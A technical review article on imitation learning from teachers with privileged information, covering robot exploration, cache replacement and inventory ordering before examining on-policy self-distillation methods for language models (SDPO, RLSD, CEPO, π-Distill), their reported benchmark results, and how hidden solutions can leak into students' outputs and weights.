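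In *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues had good results training a robot to explore with a clairvoyant teacher, even though the teacher already knows the map that the robot lacks. The robot chooses where to take its next measurement in an unknown place, and its reward is the share of the surfaces it has covered. During training, the teacher uses the full map to compute how much each choice would add, and the student learns to predict those values from the measurements so far. Choudhury and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to imitating a "hallucinating oracle", which averages the clairvoyant values over all maps consistent with the measurements.

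The method works here because the reward directly measures the information gathered. The teacher takes many measurements because they are the goal, though it never needs one to find out where to go. If each new measurement adds less the more the robot has seen, and travel is unconstrained, always choosing the measurement with the largest expected immediate gain achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best policy's reward. The same guarantee holds for the student, minus a loss from its training errors. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017), a longer companion paper, adds that immediate gains are also easier to learn. When fuel is limited, the teacher must consider the value of the whole remaining route, and the student's performance is guaranteed only relative to the hallucinating oracle.

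Choudhury and colleagues trained students on 100 flat maps and tested them on another 100. On maps made of parallel lines, a rule of thumb for finding the hidden backs of objects did better than one for going where the map is most uncertain. When blocks were scattered around the edges, the uncertainty rule eventually did better. The student beat both rules on both kinds of map, presumably because it had learned where objects tend to be. It did worse than the uncertainty rule in simulated forests with randomly placed trees, where there is less of a pattern to learn. Another student, trained only on simulated offices, circled a desk in data recorded in the real world.

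### Caches and stockrooms

Some systems still do well by copying the planner's actions. A processor's cache stores a small part of the computer's memory for fast access, and when it is full, it must evict a block to make room for a new one. Belady's rule, published in 1966, evicts the block whose next use is farthest in the future. A real cache can't follow this rule because it doesn't know future accesses, but a program can apply it to a recording of memory accesses, because evictions don't change which memory the software accesses next.

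Liu, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation Learning Approach for Cache Replacement*, trained a network called Parrot to make the same evictions as Belady's rule from past accesses alone. They used DAgger, so the labels covered the cache contents that Parrot's own mistakes produced. On one benchmark, Belady's rule had to look 2,600 accesses ahead to achieve 80% of its advantage over evicting the least recently used block. Without those future accesses as input, Parrot still had a hit rate over 20% higher than the best earlier policy's on 13 memory-intensive programs, and 61% higher than the least-recently-used rule's on a web-search workload.

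Software repeats itself, so past accesses probably determine much of what comes next. If so, a policy that sees only those accesses could infer much of the information behind Belady's labels. Liu and colleagues present Parrot as a proof of concept because running the network could take more time than the extra cache hits save. *CacheMind* (2026) describes several lighter policies that learn from Belady's rule. One of them, Mockingjay, predicts how long it will be until each block's next use, which preserves some of the information about magnitude that is lost when a label only names the block to evict.

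Copying is riskier for a shop that orders stock. In hindsight, the best order is exactly the quantity that customers wanted, so the labels contain the demand but not the costs of ordering too much or too little. Suppose that demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each lost sale costs 9 and each leftover item costs 1. A student trained on these labels with squared error orders 50, and its average cost is 125. Ordering 90 costs only 45 on average, because running out costs much more than having leftovers.

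*Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) avoids the problem by not using order labels. It assigns each order a single cost covering its whole lifetime and trains the network to minimise that cost. In the example above, the average cost over past demand is lowest for an order of 90.

The Chinese retailer JD.com has used order labels in practice. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) describes an earlier system there that learned to predict the orders of an oracle policy. Zhao, Yu and colleagues developed a newer system with the company, described in *ORPR* (2025). A simulator replays past demand for every candidate stock level and records the value of the stock held and the sales lost. An optimiser then picks the levels that minimise stock while keeping lost sales under a limit, and these become the labels. Unlike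 demand figures alone, the labels account for costs. They also depend less on one day's luck, because each level has to serve for a whole replay period.

Zhao and colleagues did not consider the labels sufficient, because the network fits them imperfectly, the optimiser's solutions differ from the real optimum, and a fixed model adapts badly to promotions. They added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards orders for being close to the labels and for outperforming them in simulation on both stock turnover and lost sales.

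They tested the system on 331 products, in three categories of snacks and pastries, from 1 September to 1 October 2025. Compared with the company's existing algorithm, holding costs were 29.95% lower, stock turned over 5.27 days faster and the in-stock rate rose by 2.29%. The trial compared two complete systems, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the hindsight labels and how much from the reinforcement learning that corrected them.

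## Language models taught by a copy that has seen the answer

On-policy self-distillation gets its labels from a second copy of the language model, which has extra information in its input, usually a correct solution. It uses a model to produce the labels because no program can find the best next token in a half-finished solution to a maths problem, whereas replaying past demand is enough to find a shop's best order.

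### The training loop

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the student writes a response of up to 1,024 tokens from the problem alone. The teacher's input contains the problem, its worked solution and an instruction to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way, followed by the student's response as if the teacher had written it. Without writing anything itself, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in the response, in a single pass over the text. Training moves the student's probabilities at the same positions towards the teacher's.

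Let $x$ be the problem, $z$ the worked solution and $y$ the student's response, with $y_{<n}$ for the part before token $n$. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x,z,y_{<n}) \,\|\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

The teacher keeps the weights that the model had before training, and only the student changes.

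As in DAgger, the teacher labels every position the student reaches, so the student also learns from wrong responses, which filtering discards. The method assumes that a model can follow a solution more easily than it can find one. If a problem is so hard that the model cannot understand the solution, the teacher's probabilities are of little use.

The teacher and student differed most at words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so". For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the average divergence was 0.85 at these words and 0.14 at mathematical terms. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* therefore caps how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss at a given position, which prevented a decline in accuracy during training.

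*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses other kinds of hidden information. When a program fails, the teacher receives the error message. If another of the model's attempts at the same problem succeeded, the teacher also receives that attempt, so nobody has to write a solution. In a small example, the model is asked to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and its function includes $n$. The teacher also sees a comment that $n$ should not be included. The teacher's probabilities then differ from the student's mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

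Their method, SDPO, gives each possible next token $a$ the weight

$$A_n(a) = \log_2\frac{\pi_T(a \mid x,z,y_{<n})}{\pi_S(a \mid x,y_{<n})}$$

and makes tokens with a positive weight more likely. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the weight is 1. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.4, the weight is −3.

### Reported gains

Both papers compare self-distillation with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO samples several responses to each problem and gives every token in a response the same weight, which is positive if the response scored above the group's average. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, the weights are zero.

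*Self-Distilled Reasoner* tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics competitions: the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament.

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, 100 steps | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
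| 4 billion | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The "best" columns show the highest score each method reached on each competition during training, which overstates the performance of both. After a fixed 100 steps, self-distillation had gained 5.4 points with the smallest model but only 0.2 and 1.6 with the others, and longer training could make accuracy collapse. But self-distillation needed only one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each, or as much as 125 times the text.

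Hübotter and colleagues report larger gains. On 131 programming-contest problems, SDPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many responses. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Part of the gain on the programming problems came from the feedback and part from giving each token its own weight. When the researchers averaged the weights over each response, so that all its tokens got the same weight, SDPO still did better than GRPO but not as well as with separate weights.

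SDPO's responses were also, on average, less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and got the answer wrong.

### Expressions of doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with SDPO on mathematics. The responses again became shorter, but accuracy fell. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which reasoning models often write when a step may be wrong.

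They counted ten such words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 problems that it could solve only some of the time, and varied the amount of help in its input. The full solution, when included, was an earlier correct response with all its reasoning.

| Extra input | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
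|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of the solution only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The full solution, which gave the model a complete line of reasoning to retrace, reduced doubt words from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. Much of that drop came from the responses being seven times shorter, but the rate also fell, from about 14 to 4.7 per thousand tokens. With only the final write-up, the model usually reached the right answer but used nearly as many doubt words as it did without help.

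To test whether this affects a student, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on 800 correct responses the model had written without help and the other on 800 it had written with the full solution in its input. The scores are percentages on four sets of competition and textbook problems.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
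| Fine-tuned on unguided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Fine-tuned on solution-guided responses | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every response in both sets was correct, so wrong answers cannot explain the difference. The guided responses taught the model to write as though it already had the solution. But they averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the unguided responses, so this experiment cannot show whether the difference came from the loss of doubt or from the loss of other content in the longer responses.

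A teacher with a full solution in its input has little need to check a step, just as the informed teacher at the two doors has little need to listen. The student can find out whether an approach works only by trying it, so it does need to check, but the teacher's labels give checking a low probability.

The same thing happened when the model trained on its own responses. SDPO with the full solution lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO raised both slightly. Accuracy fell less when the teacher received only the final write-up. Updating the teacher along with the student made the drop larger, probably because the teacher became more confident as the student did. Hübotter and colleagues had found that updating the teacher slowly helped a little on programming problems.

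Kim and colleagues also tested the doubt words directly. They trained the model with GRPO but gave each of the ten words a weight of −0.5 or lower wherever it appeared, even in correct responses. The responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This training used no hidden solution, so the result is good evidence that discouraging these words can do harm. It is weaker evidence that doubt is what matters, because a word like "check" also introduces useful work, and penalising common words could disrupt the model's writing in other ways. Similarly penalising ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would help to settle this.

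### Why chemistry improved and mathematics got worse

In chemistry, SDPO removed the same kinds of words and accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions come from the same types. The programming study used the same 131 problems for training and testing, although half of the test cases were hidden during training. The mathematics set, by contrast, has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the models were tested on separate competitions.

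A student model that calculates molecular weights hundreds of times can learn the procedure and stop rechecking it. But on an unfamiliar competition problem, its first approach is often wrong, and it has to detect the error and try another approach.

Kim and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the number of mathematics problems in training from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training set with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On new competition problems, students trained with GRPO improved as the training set grew. Those trained with SDPO did worst after training on the fewest problems, despite their high training scores, and remained below the original model even with the full dataset. The experiment varied only the number of mathematics problems, so it does not rule out that chemistry problems also inherently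 need less checking.

### The teacher's thinking mode

The teacher and student often differ in more than access to the hidden solution, so comparing a trained student with the original model does not show how much the student gained from that solution. For example, only one of them may use thinking mode, a setting in Qwen3 models that makes the model write a long passage of reasoning before its answer. This setting has a large effect on scores. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* reports 75.8% on AIME 2024 for the 8-billion-parameter model with thinking on, and *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports 25.0% with it off.

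*Self-Distilled Reasoner* used a teacher with thinking on and a student that trained with thinking off, because this combination worked best. The student could therefore improve by picking up habits from the model's existing thinking mode, without learning anything from the worked solutions.

One simple control is to remove the solution from the teacher's input and change nothing else. If teacher and student use the same mode, they are then identical at the start, so the loss is zero and the student learns nothing. If their modes differ, the teacher's probabilities still differ from the student's, and any improvement must come from something other than the solution.

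### Six versions of each solution

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They collected 5,319 mathematics problems and prepared six versions of each solution, from the bare answer to the complete reasoning. All six ended with the same answer. In another control, they gave the teacher the answer to a different problem.

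During training, the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off. The table shows how many percentage points the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved on 384 held-out problems after 100 training steps, when tested with thinking on.

| The teacher's extra input | Average length in tokens | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| Answer to another problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
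| Central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Ordered steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 |
| Complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

A teacher given no solution still produced more than half of the largest improvement, and one given a wrong answer did about as well. The polished solution added 1.30 points, but that result was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for six comparisons. On three outside competitions, students gained an average of about 4.1 points after 50 steps when the teacher saw no solution or a wrong answer, but only 2.3 when it saw the complete reasoning.

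The improvement was largest on problems the original model had failed in all four attempts with thinking off. With thinking on, the original model already solved those problems 62% of the time. This fits the idea that training mostly helped the student use an ability the original model already had.

The solution had a larger effect on SmolLM3, another open model, with 3 billion parameters. After 50 steps, students trained with the complete reasoning scored 2.0 points higher in thinking mode than students trained without a solution, but 10.6 points lower when answering directly. By step 100, both groups had fallen below the original model in thinking mode.

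Zhang and colleagues then trained the student with thinking turned on. The problems, solutions and tests stayed the same, but training with any of the three types of solution now made the Qwen student worse than the original model. The cause is uncertain, because the responses were also much longer and the loss covered only their first 1,024 tokens.

These runs also complicate the explanation based on doubt. The teacher gave lower probabilities than the student to words such as "wait", "but" and "check" in both direct and thinking responses, yet students improved with one type of response and got worse with the other. Weakening the loss at these words barely changed how often the student used them. The words may still matter more in long responses.

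### Solutions to the wrong problem

*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* tested teachers with thinking on and with it off, while its students had thinking off throughout. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests for the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 35.6% before training.

| Teacher | Extra input | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | Correct solution | 59.5% |
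| Thinking off | Solution to another problem | 67.6% |
| Thinking on | Correct solution | 59.4% |
| Thinking on | None | 60.3% |

The teacher cannot have learned how to solve the current problem from the solution to another one. That solution may have made the teacher favour longer or more careful reasoning, and the correct solution may have partly undone this by giving away the answer. The study found that the changes in the student's predictions were more like the effect of the model's own thinking mode than the effect of the solution. But inputs taken from other problems produced much of the same resemblance, so this measurement doesn't settle what the student learned.

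The benefit depended on the subject. When the model trained on science problems, with a teacher that saw the correct solution and had thinking turned off, its average over four tests rose only from 52.8% to 53.3%.

### A teacher that can solve but not correct

The hidden solution makes the teacher more capable. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, selected problems that a Qwen3 model had failed in all 12 attempts. In new attempts, models of three sizes solved 0% to 3% of these problems without the solution and 41% to 64% with it. A solution to a different problem hardly helped. Only about 46% of the successful responses that needed the solution contained a complete derivation of their own.

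The teacher was also good at recovering from the student's mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal cut off student responses shortly after an error and asked the teacher to continue. It reached a valid solution in 48.5–66% of cases without the worked solution and in 74.5–88.5% with it.

The teacher was surprisingly bad at noticing mistakes. For each model size, the researchers took 200 student responses in which two stronger models had located an error, and cut each one twice, once before the error and once after it. The teacher then had to judge whether each piece was correct so far. With the worked solution, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the pieces that contained an error, and it judged both pieces from the same response correctly in 6.5% to 13.0% of cases. Between 3% and 21% of its responses contained no readable verdict and counted as wrong, which lowers these figures. Still, for the two larger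 models, seeing the solution made the teacher less likely to flag an error.

These results are compatible because a teacher can continue correctly after an error by starting again from the worked solution, without having located the error. However, the main expected benefit of the method was a signal showing the student where its own reasoning went wrong.

Training uses the teacher's probabilities, not its stated verdicts, and the probabilities could still contain the information. Qiu and Agarwal checked whether the teacher differed more from the student on wrong responses than on right ones. In most settings it did so about half the time, as expected by chance. They also used the teacher's probabilities to choose among four possible continuations just before an error. This raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for the smallest model, but made no reliable difference for the others.

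### Students whose teachers lacked the solution

Qiu and Agarwal then compared students whose teachers had seen the worked solution with students whose teachers had seen only the problem. During training, the teachers had thinking on and the students had it off. When tested on five recent competitions with thinking off, the students whose teachers had seen only the problem scored higher after 100 steps, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the three model sizes. The difference for the smallest model could be due to chance. When the students were tested with thinking on, the differences were small and inconsistent.

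Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage because the student gains from the difference between two modes of the same model. The gain was small on problems that the model had failed in all of 16 attempts with thinking off. After training on these problems about 16 times, the students still solved only 3–7% of them with thinking off, compared with 62–78% with it on.

After 20 steps, the students whose teachers had the solution were ahead by 1.0 to 1.9 points, but they later lost that lead. When teacher and student both had thinking on, so that only the solution could cause learning, the standard method ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below the original model. A modified method that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that depends on having the solution ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original model. Worked solutions can therefore help, but students do not reliably benefit from them under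 the standard loss.

The studies disagree about whether training helps when the student and teacher both have thinking off. Qiu and Agarwal found no lasting gain, whereas *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* found a lasting 24-point gain. Its students wrote up to 4,096 tokens per response instead of 1,024 and trained for three times as many steps. It also used a much tighter cap on the loss and, in testing, a setting that discourages repeated words. Any of these could explain the different results.

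### Averages of many teachers

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, give a more general reason why worked solutions transfer badly: the student learns only the averaged teacher. Self-distillation failed in every mathematics setting they tested, but it worked when the hidden information was a rule that applied to every case, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that come before each conversation) or a general preference about how to respond.

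If the hidden text is always the same, such as an instruction to answer in French, averaging over it changes nothing and the student can match the teacher exactly. A worked solution, however, differs for each problem. Suppose two substitutions look equally promising for an integral, and the hidden solution always uses the right one. The teacher writes it down confidently and continues. A student that cannot tell which is right learns to pick either one with the same confidence, and gets less practice in checking its choice.

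A stronger student might be able to work out which substitution to use, since the integral determines which one works. Robert and Qader treat hidden information as safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it has at deployment, and harmful if the student would have to presuppose or memorise it. By this standard, a list of the qualities of a good answer is less risky than a full solution, because it does not commit the student to one path. A student that presupposes a solution may even refer to one that is not in its input.

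### Beyond small models and mathematics

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, often from the Qwen3 family, working on competition mathematics. It is unclear whether larger models would benefit more. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and that SDPO did worse than GRPO with an older model of 1.5 billion parameters. They suggest that a stronger model makes better use of feedback in its input. But in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the smallest model gained the most. Neither paper tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

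The few results from agents, which work on a task over many steps, are mixed. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports that the success rate of a model with 4 billion parameters on held-out tasks fell from 13.3% after 5 training steps to 9.8% after 10 and zero after 15. Over the same period, the model's choice of tokens became far more random, which the paper attributes to targets that the model could not reach without the hidden information.

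*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of hidden information on three sets of agent tasks and found that some helped the student. The student tended to learn more from information that changed the model's predictions mainly at the steps where the student had made a mistake. This was a better guide than how much the information improved the teacher's own success, which was unreliable. Before training, researchers can measure where the predictions change, and using this to choose the information for each task worked better than choosing at random. Good hidden information combined with GRPO sped up early learning, but it could become redundant later and encourage overfitting on small datasets.

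## How hidden information leaks into outputs and weights

Researchers use "leakage" for three different problems. Suppose a hospital trains a student model to diagnose patients from case descriptions by imitating a teacher that also reads a specialist's confidential notes. First, the student may later write "the specialist's notes say pneumonia" about a patient who has no such notes. Second, it may store the training patients' diagnoses in its weights and reproduce the specialist's conclusions for those patients but not for new ones. Third, someone who already has a patient's file may be able to tell from the student's behaviour that the hospital trained on it.

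Each problem can occur without the others. A student can mention notes without having stored any diagnosis, or store every diagnosis without ever mentioning notes. A file can also leave a detectable trace in a student that cannot reproduce its contents.

### Citing a solution that does not exist

Yang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model, which answers questions about images and text, cited a source that was not in its input. They trained it on hard problems by on-policy self-distillation, with a teacher that read a complete, verified solution by a much larger model.

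In one example, the trained model has to decide whether the average of a sample of prices is within $1 of the population's average. Its input contains no reference solution, but the model writes that "the reference solution uses 9 values" and therefore assumes nine prices. Later it writes that the reference solution's answer is "No", which contradicts its own calculation, and it starts rechecking its work.

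This behaviour became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

The example alone does not show whether the model recalled the nine values from a stored solution or made them up. One way to find out is to compare such claims with the real solutions. If the model had stored the solutions, its claims should be right much more often on training problems than on new ones. Yang and colleagues report how often the model cited a solution, but not how often the citation was correct.

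### The gradient argument

Their explanation starts from the part of the loss that no student can remove. For one training example with hidden solution $z$, the gradient of the loss splits into two sums (leaving out the student's observation, which is the same throughout):

$$g(z) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_S(a) \;-\; \sum_a \big[\pi_T(a \mid z) - \bar\pi(a)\big]\,\nabla\log\pi_S(a).$$

The sum with $\bar\pi$ alone moves the student towards the averaged teacher. The sum with the brackets depends on the particular solution. It averages to zero over all the solutions that could have come with the problem, but its typical size grows as the teacher relies more on the solution.

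Early in training, the student is far from the averaged teacher, so updates mostly move it towards that teacher and accuracy rises. As the student gets close, this part of the update shrinks, while the solution-specific part stays as large as before. Yang and colleagues argue that the solution-specific updates do not cancel out in practice, because each update changes the model that the next one starts from. Over time, these updates store links between problems and their solutions in the weights. This would explain both the early peak in accuracy and the later decline.

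However, the argument requires finite data. Suppose a student assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two substitutions for an integral, and the hidden solution uses the first. The update then favours the first substitution. If the same integral came back with a newly drawn solution each time, later updates would favour the second equally often, and the effects would largely cancel. In a real dataset, the integral comes back with the same solution every time, so the updates add up. This would happen even if every update used the whole dataset and had no noise, because a student gets its training loss below the floor by storing the problem-solution pairs. Noise from small batches has no preferred direction, and a lower learning rate reduces it. If a link between problems and solutions also held for new problems, learning it would be learning to solve them.

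Memorized answers are an unlikely cause of the decline in accuracy, because few if any problems seem to have come up twice. The training set has about 123,000 problems and each step used 256, so 100 steps cover at most 25,600 problems, or about a fifth of the set. Accuracy was already falling after about 5,000 problems. These figures assume that the runs that measured leakage used the same settings as the main ones.

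### Why averaging keeps the phrase

A student can learn to mention a reference solution without memorising one, because every informed teacher has a reference solution in its input. Suppose the teacher starts a phrase such as "the reference solution says" at one position in 500, whatever the solution contains. The averaged teacher then starts the phrase at the same rate, as does a student that matches it perfectly. A 1,000-token response from that student has an 86% chance of containing the phrase at least once.

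Yang and colleagues mention that a teacher that favours a phrase like "according to the hint" passes it on to the student, but they attribute leakage to the solution-specific part of the gradient. This habit comes entirely from the part they call benign. The phrase is equally likely for every solution, so it adds nothing to the mutual information between the teacher's words and the solution. Training on more problems or more solutions per problem would not remove the habit.

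The words that follow the phrase do depend on the solution. A student that writes "the reference solution says" without having a solution can only guess what comes next. It may then treat its guess as evidence, as in self-delusion. This probably happened in the example with the prices. A teacher that has read "No" in the solution and sees the student's calculation heading towards "Yes" is likely to write that the reference solution disagrees. The student can learn to write such objections without being able to tell when they are true.

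Yang and colleagues also tested whether a narrower signal would stop the leakage. One variant used only the teacher's most probable token as the target, and another adjusted only the student's most probable token. Leakage increased with both variants and with the full method. It was highest with the teacher's top token and lowest with the student's.

They explain this ranking by the number of tokens through which solution-specific information enters the gradient, but the full method has the most such tokens and ranked in the middle. They add that the teacher's top token leaks more because it concentrates the information in one place.

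The experiment does not show whether the student stored answers or learned a habit of citing solutions, because the habit would produce the same ranking. When the target is the teacher's top token, a phrase that the teacher would start 51% of the time becomes the only correct output. If training adjusts only the student's top token, it rarely promotes a phrase that the student would not have started itself. A teacher that reads the solution but never mentions it would make a more informative test, because the student could then store answers but could not pick up the habit.

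According to Yang and colleagues, changing how the teacher is updated does not solve the problem either. If the teacher stays fixed, the student stops improving once it matches the teacher's average. If the teacher changes along with the student, the target moves and can get worse. They also suggest, but do not measure, a feedback loop in which a model that has stored clues to the solutions becomes a teacher that relies more heavily on the solutions.

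### Letting the verifier choose the direction

Their remedy, RLSD, stops copying the teacher. Each response gets its usual GRPO weight $A$, based on whether a program finds the answer correct. The informed teacher only adjusts the size of this weight at each token:

$$A_n = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_n,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big], \qquad w_n = \left(\frac{\pi_T(y_n)}{\pi_S(y_n)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}.$$

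The clip function keeps $w_n$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The factor in square brackets is always positive, so every token in a correct response becomes more likely and every token in an incorrect one becomes less likely.

Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3. In a correct response, $w_n$ is 2. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip reduces this to 1.2, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the token gets 1.1 times the usual weight. In an incorrect response, $w_n$ is 0.5, which the clip raises to 0.8, so the token gets 0.9 times the usual penalty. Yang and colleagues started training with these settings and lowered $\lambda$ to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. The teacher therefore never changes a token's weight by more than 10%, and it has no influence in the last three quarters of training.

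| Method | Average accuracy on five visual reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.49% |
| GRPO | 53.86% |
| Self-distillation | 52.49% |
| SDPO | 52.74% |
| GRPO and self-distillation combined | 52.91% |
| RLSD | 56.18% |

RLSD's gain of 2.32 points over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment. The comparison with plain self-distillation is harder to interpret, because self-distillation used a learning rate ten times as high and full solutions, while RLSD used only final answers. The combined method used the same learning rate as GRPO and scored 0.95 points lower, which is better evidence that copying the informed teacher hurt performance.

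Yang and colleagues give a proof that RLSD cannot leak, but they do not report how often its students cite a solution. The most convincing part of the proof is that only tokens the student wrote itself affect the update, so training can almost never teach it a phrase that it practically never uses. They also claim that hidden information cannot affect the direction of the update. This is true for each token separately but not for the update as a whole, because increasing one token's weight and reducing another's changes the direction of the summed update.

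The verifier's verdict also depends on the hidden answer. If a model trains on the same problem many times, GRPO rewards it whenever its final answer is right, even if it has only memorized that answer. RLSD should prevent most mentions of unseen solutions, but it protects less against memorized answers than the proof suggests.

### Comparing a right answer with a wrong one

RLSD compares a teacher that has an answer with a student that has none. Some tokens differ between the two simply because the teacher's input contains an answer. Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, replace the student in this comparison with another teacher, which receives a wrong answer from one of the student's failed attempts:

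$$w_n = \left(\frac{\pi_T(y_n \mid \text{right answer})}{\pi_T(y_n \mid \text{wrong answer})}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}.$$

If the two teachers give a step probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 3, so the step gets extra credit in a correct response. Filler words get a ratio near 1 because both teachers give them similar probabilities. Words that mention an answer should also get a ratio near 1, though Heakl and colleagues do not make this point. If both teachers give the words "the sample answer" a probability of 0.02 and the student gives them 0.001, the ratio is 20 in RLSD (teacher to student) but 1 in CEPO (teacher to teacher).

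They trained models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on geometry problems and tested them on five sets of visual mathematics and reasoning problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.73 | 58.36 |
| GRPO | 41.17 | 57.43 |
| Self-distillation | 34.96 | 56.23 |
| SDPO | 35.70 | 55.75 |
| RLSD | 40.97 | 58.51 |
| CEPO | 43.43 | 60.56 |

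(The paper prints 40.05 for RLSD with the smaller model, but its five scores average 40.97.)

CEPO used a learning rate five times that of the other methods, and training lasted only 50 steps, so some of its lead may come from faster learning. RLSD did slightly worse than GRPO with the smaller model and about one point better with the larger one, a weaker showing than its original result.

CEPO also worked best with little hidden information. The smaller model reached 43.43% accuracy when the teachers saw only final answers, 42.74% when the wrong answer came with its full reasoning, and 41.99% when both teachers read complete responses.

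Heakl and colleagues regard the poor results of self-distillation and SDPO as confirmation of leakage, but they did not measure it. They trained for 50 steps with 32 problems each, using 1,600 of the 3,000 available problems, so the students had little or no chance to memorize answers through repetition. The students could have learned to refer to a sample answer or stopped checking their work, and either could lower accuracy.

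### Agents with hidden instructions

Hidden information has also produced large gains without an obvious leakage problem. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents that call software tools over many turns. Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models and show only the actions, so the researchers built their hidden information from a much larger model's actions in successful runs. They tried three versions: the tool calls with their details, the tool names alone, and a short hint that the trained model wrote after reading the run.

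In their main method, π-Distill, one network is again both teacher and student. The teacher carries out the task, and the training objective is $\alpha J_T + (1-\alpha) J_S$, where

$$J_T = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S),$$

$$J_S = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\,R(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S).$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward for run $y$. $J_T$ trains the teacher to earn reward without straying too far from what the student would do. $J_S$ trains the student on the teacher's runs. The ratio gives more weight to runs the student could plausibly have produced, so the reward term estimates what the student would earn by itself.

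They also tested a form of self-distillation in which the student does the task and earns the reward, minus a penalty for departing from the teacher. The table gives success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model working without hidden information. The airline tasks test whether skills learned on the shop tasks carry over to another business.

| Method | Trip planning | Online shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
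| Before training | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Copying the larger model's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| Self-distillation with a reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
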